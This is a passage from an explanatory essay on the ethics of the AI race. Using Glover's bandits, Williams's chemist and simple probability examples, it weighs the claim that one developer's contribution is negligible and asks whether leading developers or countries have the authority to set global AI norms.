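Glover also attacked the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so no bandit seems to have harmed anyone, but the villagers still go hungry. An AI company reasons the same way when it considers its effect on the speed of the race negligible.

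Bernard Williams used a similar case in 1973 to reach a different conclusion. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more enthusiastically. Williams thought that simply telling George to take it ignores people's special responsibility for their own actions. An AI safety researcher deciding whether to join a leading company is in much the same position.

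In the break-even example, hurrying raises the chance of a disaster caused by the home country's own system from 3 to 12 per cent, and lowers the chance of one caused by the rival only from 6 to 5 per cent. Someone who cares only about results will weigh the net increase of 8 points against the better chance of winning. Someone who thinks that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one has a strong further reason for care. Either way, the rival's likely conduct cannot excuse the 8 points, which would not exist if the home country took its time.

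The excuse is also weaker when the replacement is uncertain. Suppose care leaves some chance of an agreement under which both countries go slowly, with an outcome worth 0.95. If v is 0.5, care is better than speed as long as that chance is above about 7 per cent. The excuse is strongest for a single company in a crowded field, because others can quickly do the same work, and weakest for a country that is clearly ahead.

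### Whether being first gives a right to set norms

A lead that gives a developer power over norms does not by itself entitle the developer to use that power. A patent usually lets its owner control an invention for up to 20 years in exchange for publishing how it works. But governments grant patents under laws that they can change, and a patent gives its owner no authority over how other people should live.

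A leader might claim that its norms are better. Anthropic, for example, argues that democracies should write the rules. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a democratic government that abuses AI at home, but they can do so only in their own country. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, and an Indonesian has no vote there or in China. Democratic government is a reason to expect better rules, but it does not mean that everyone bound by those rules has consented to them.

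Other countries can give that consent themselves. Countries that copied Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research did so through their own laws and guidelines, and could have chosen a different limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the existing nuclear powers, but other countries could refuse to join, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. People have much less chance to refuse norms that are built into a product they depend on, or imposed by a country with overwhelming military power.

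The best defence of a leader's authority is that someone has to decide. The first developer of a model that can find flaws in other countries' software must choose whom to warn and who may use it, and no world body can make that choice in time. This justifies temporary decisions, which the leader has a duty to explain, but not permanent ones, because they would outlast the emergency that gave the leader its authority.

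People outside the leading countries may also judge the race differently. Suppose that the United States is the home country in the break-even example, and that a third country values a safe American win at 0.8 and a safe Chinese win at 0.7. A careful American strategy is then worth 0.694 to the third country, and a fast one 0.649. It would prefer the fast strategy only if it valued a safe Chinese win at less than 58 per cent of a safe American one. It would share the risk of disaster whichever strategy Washington chose.
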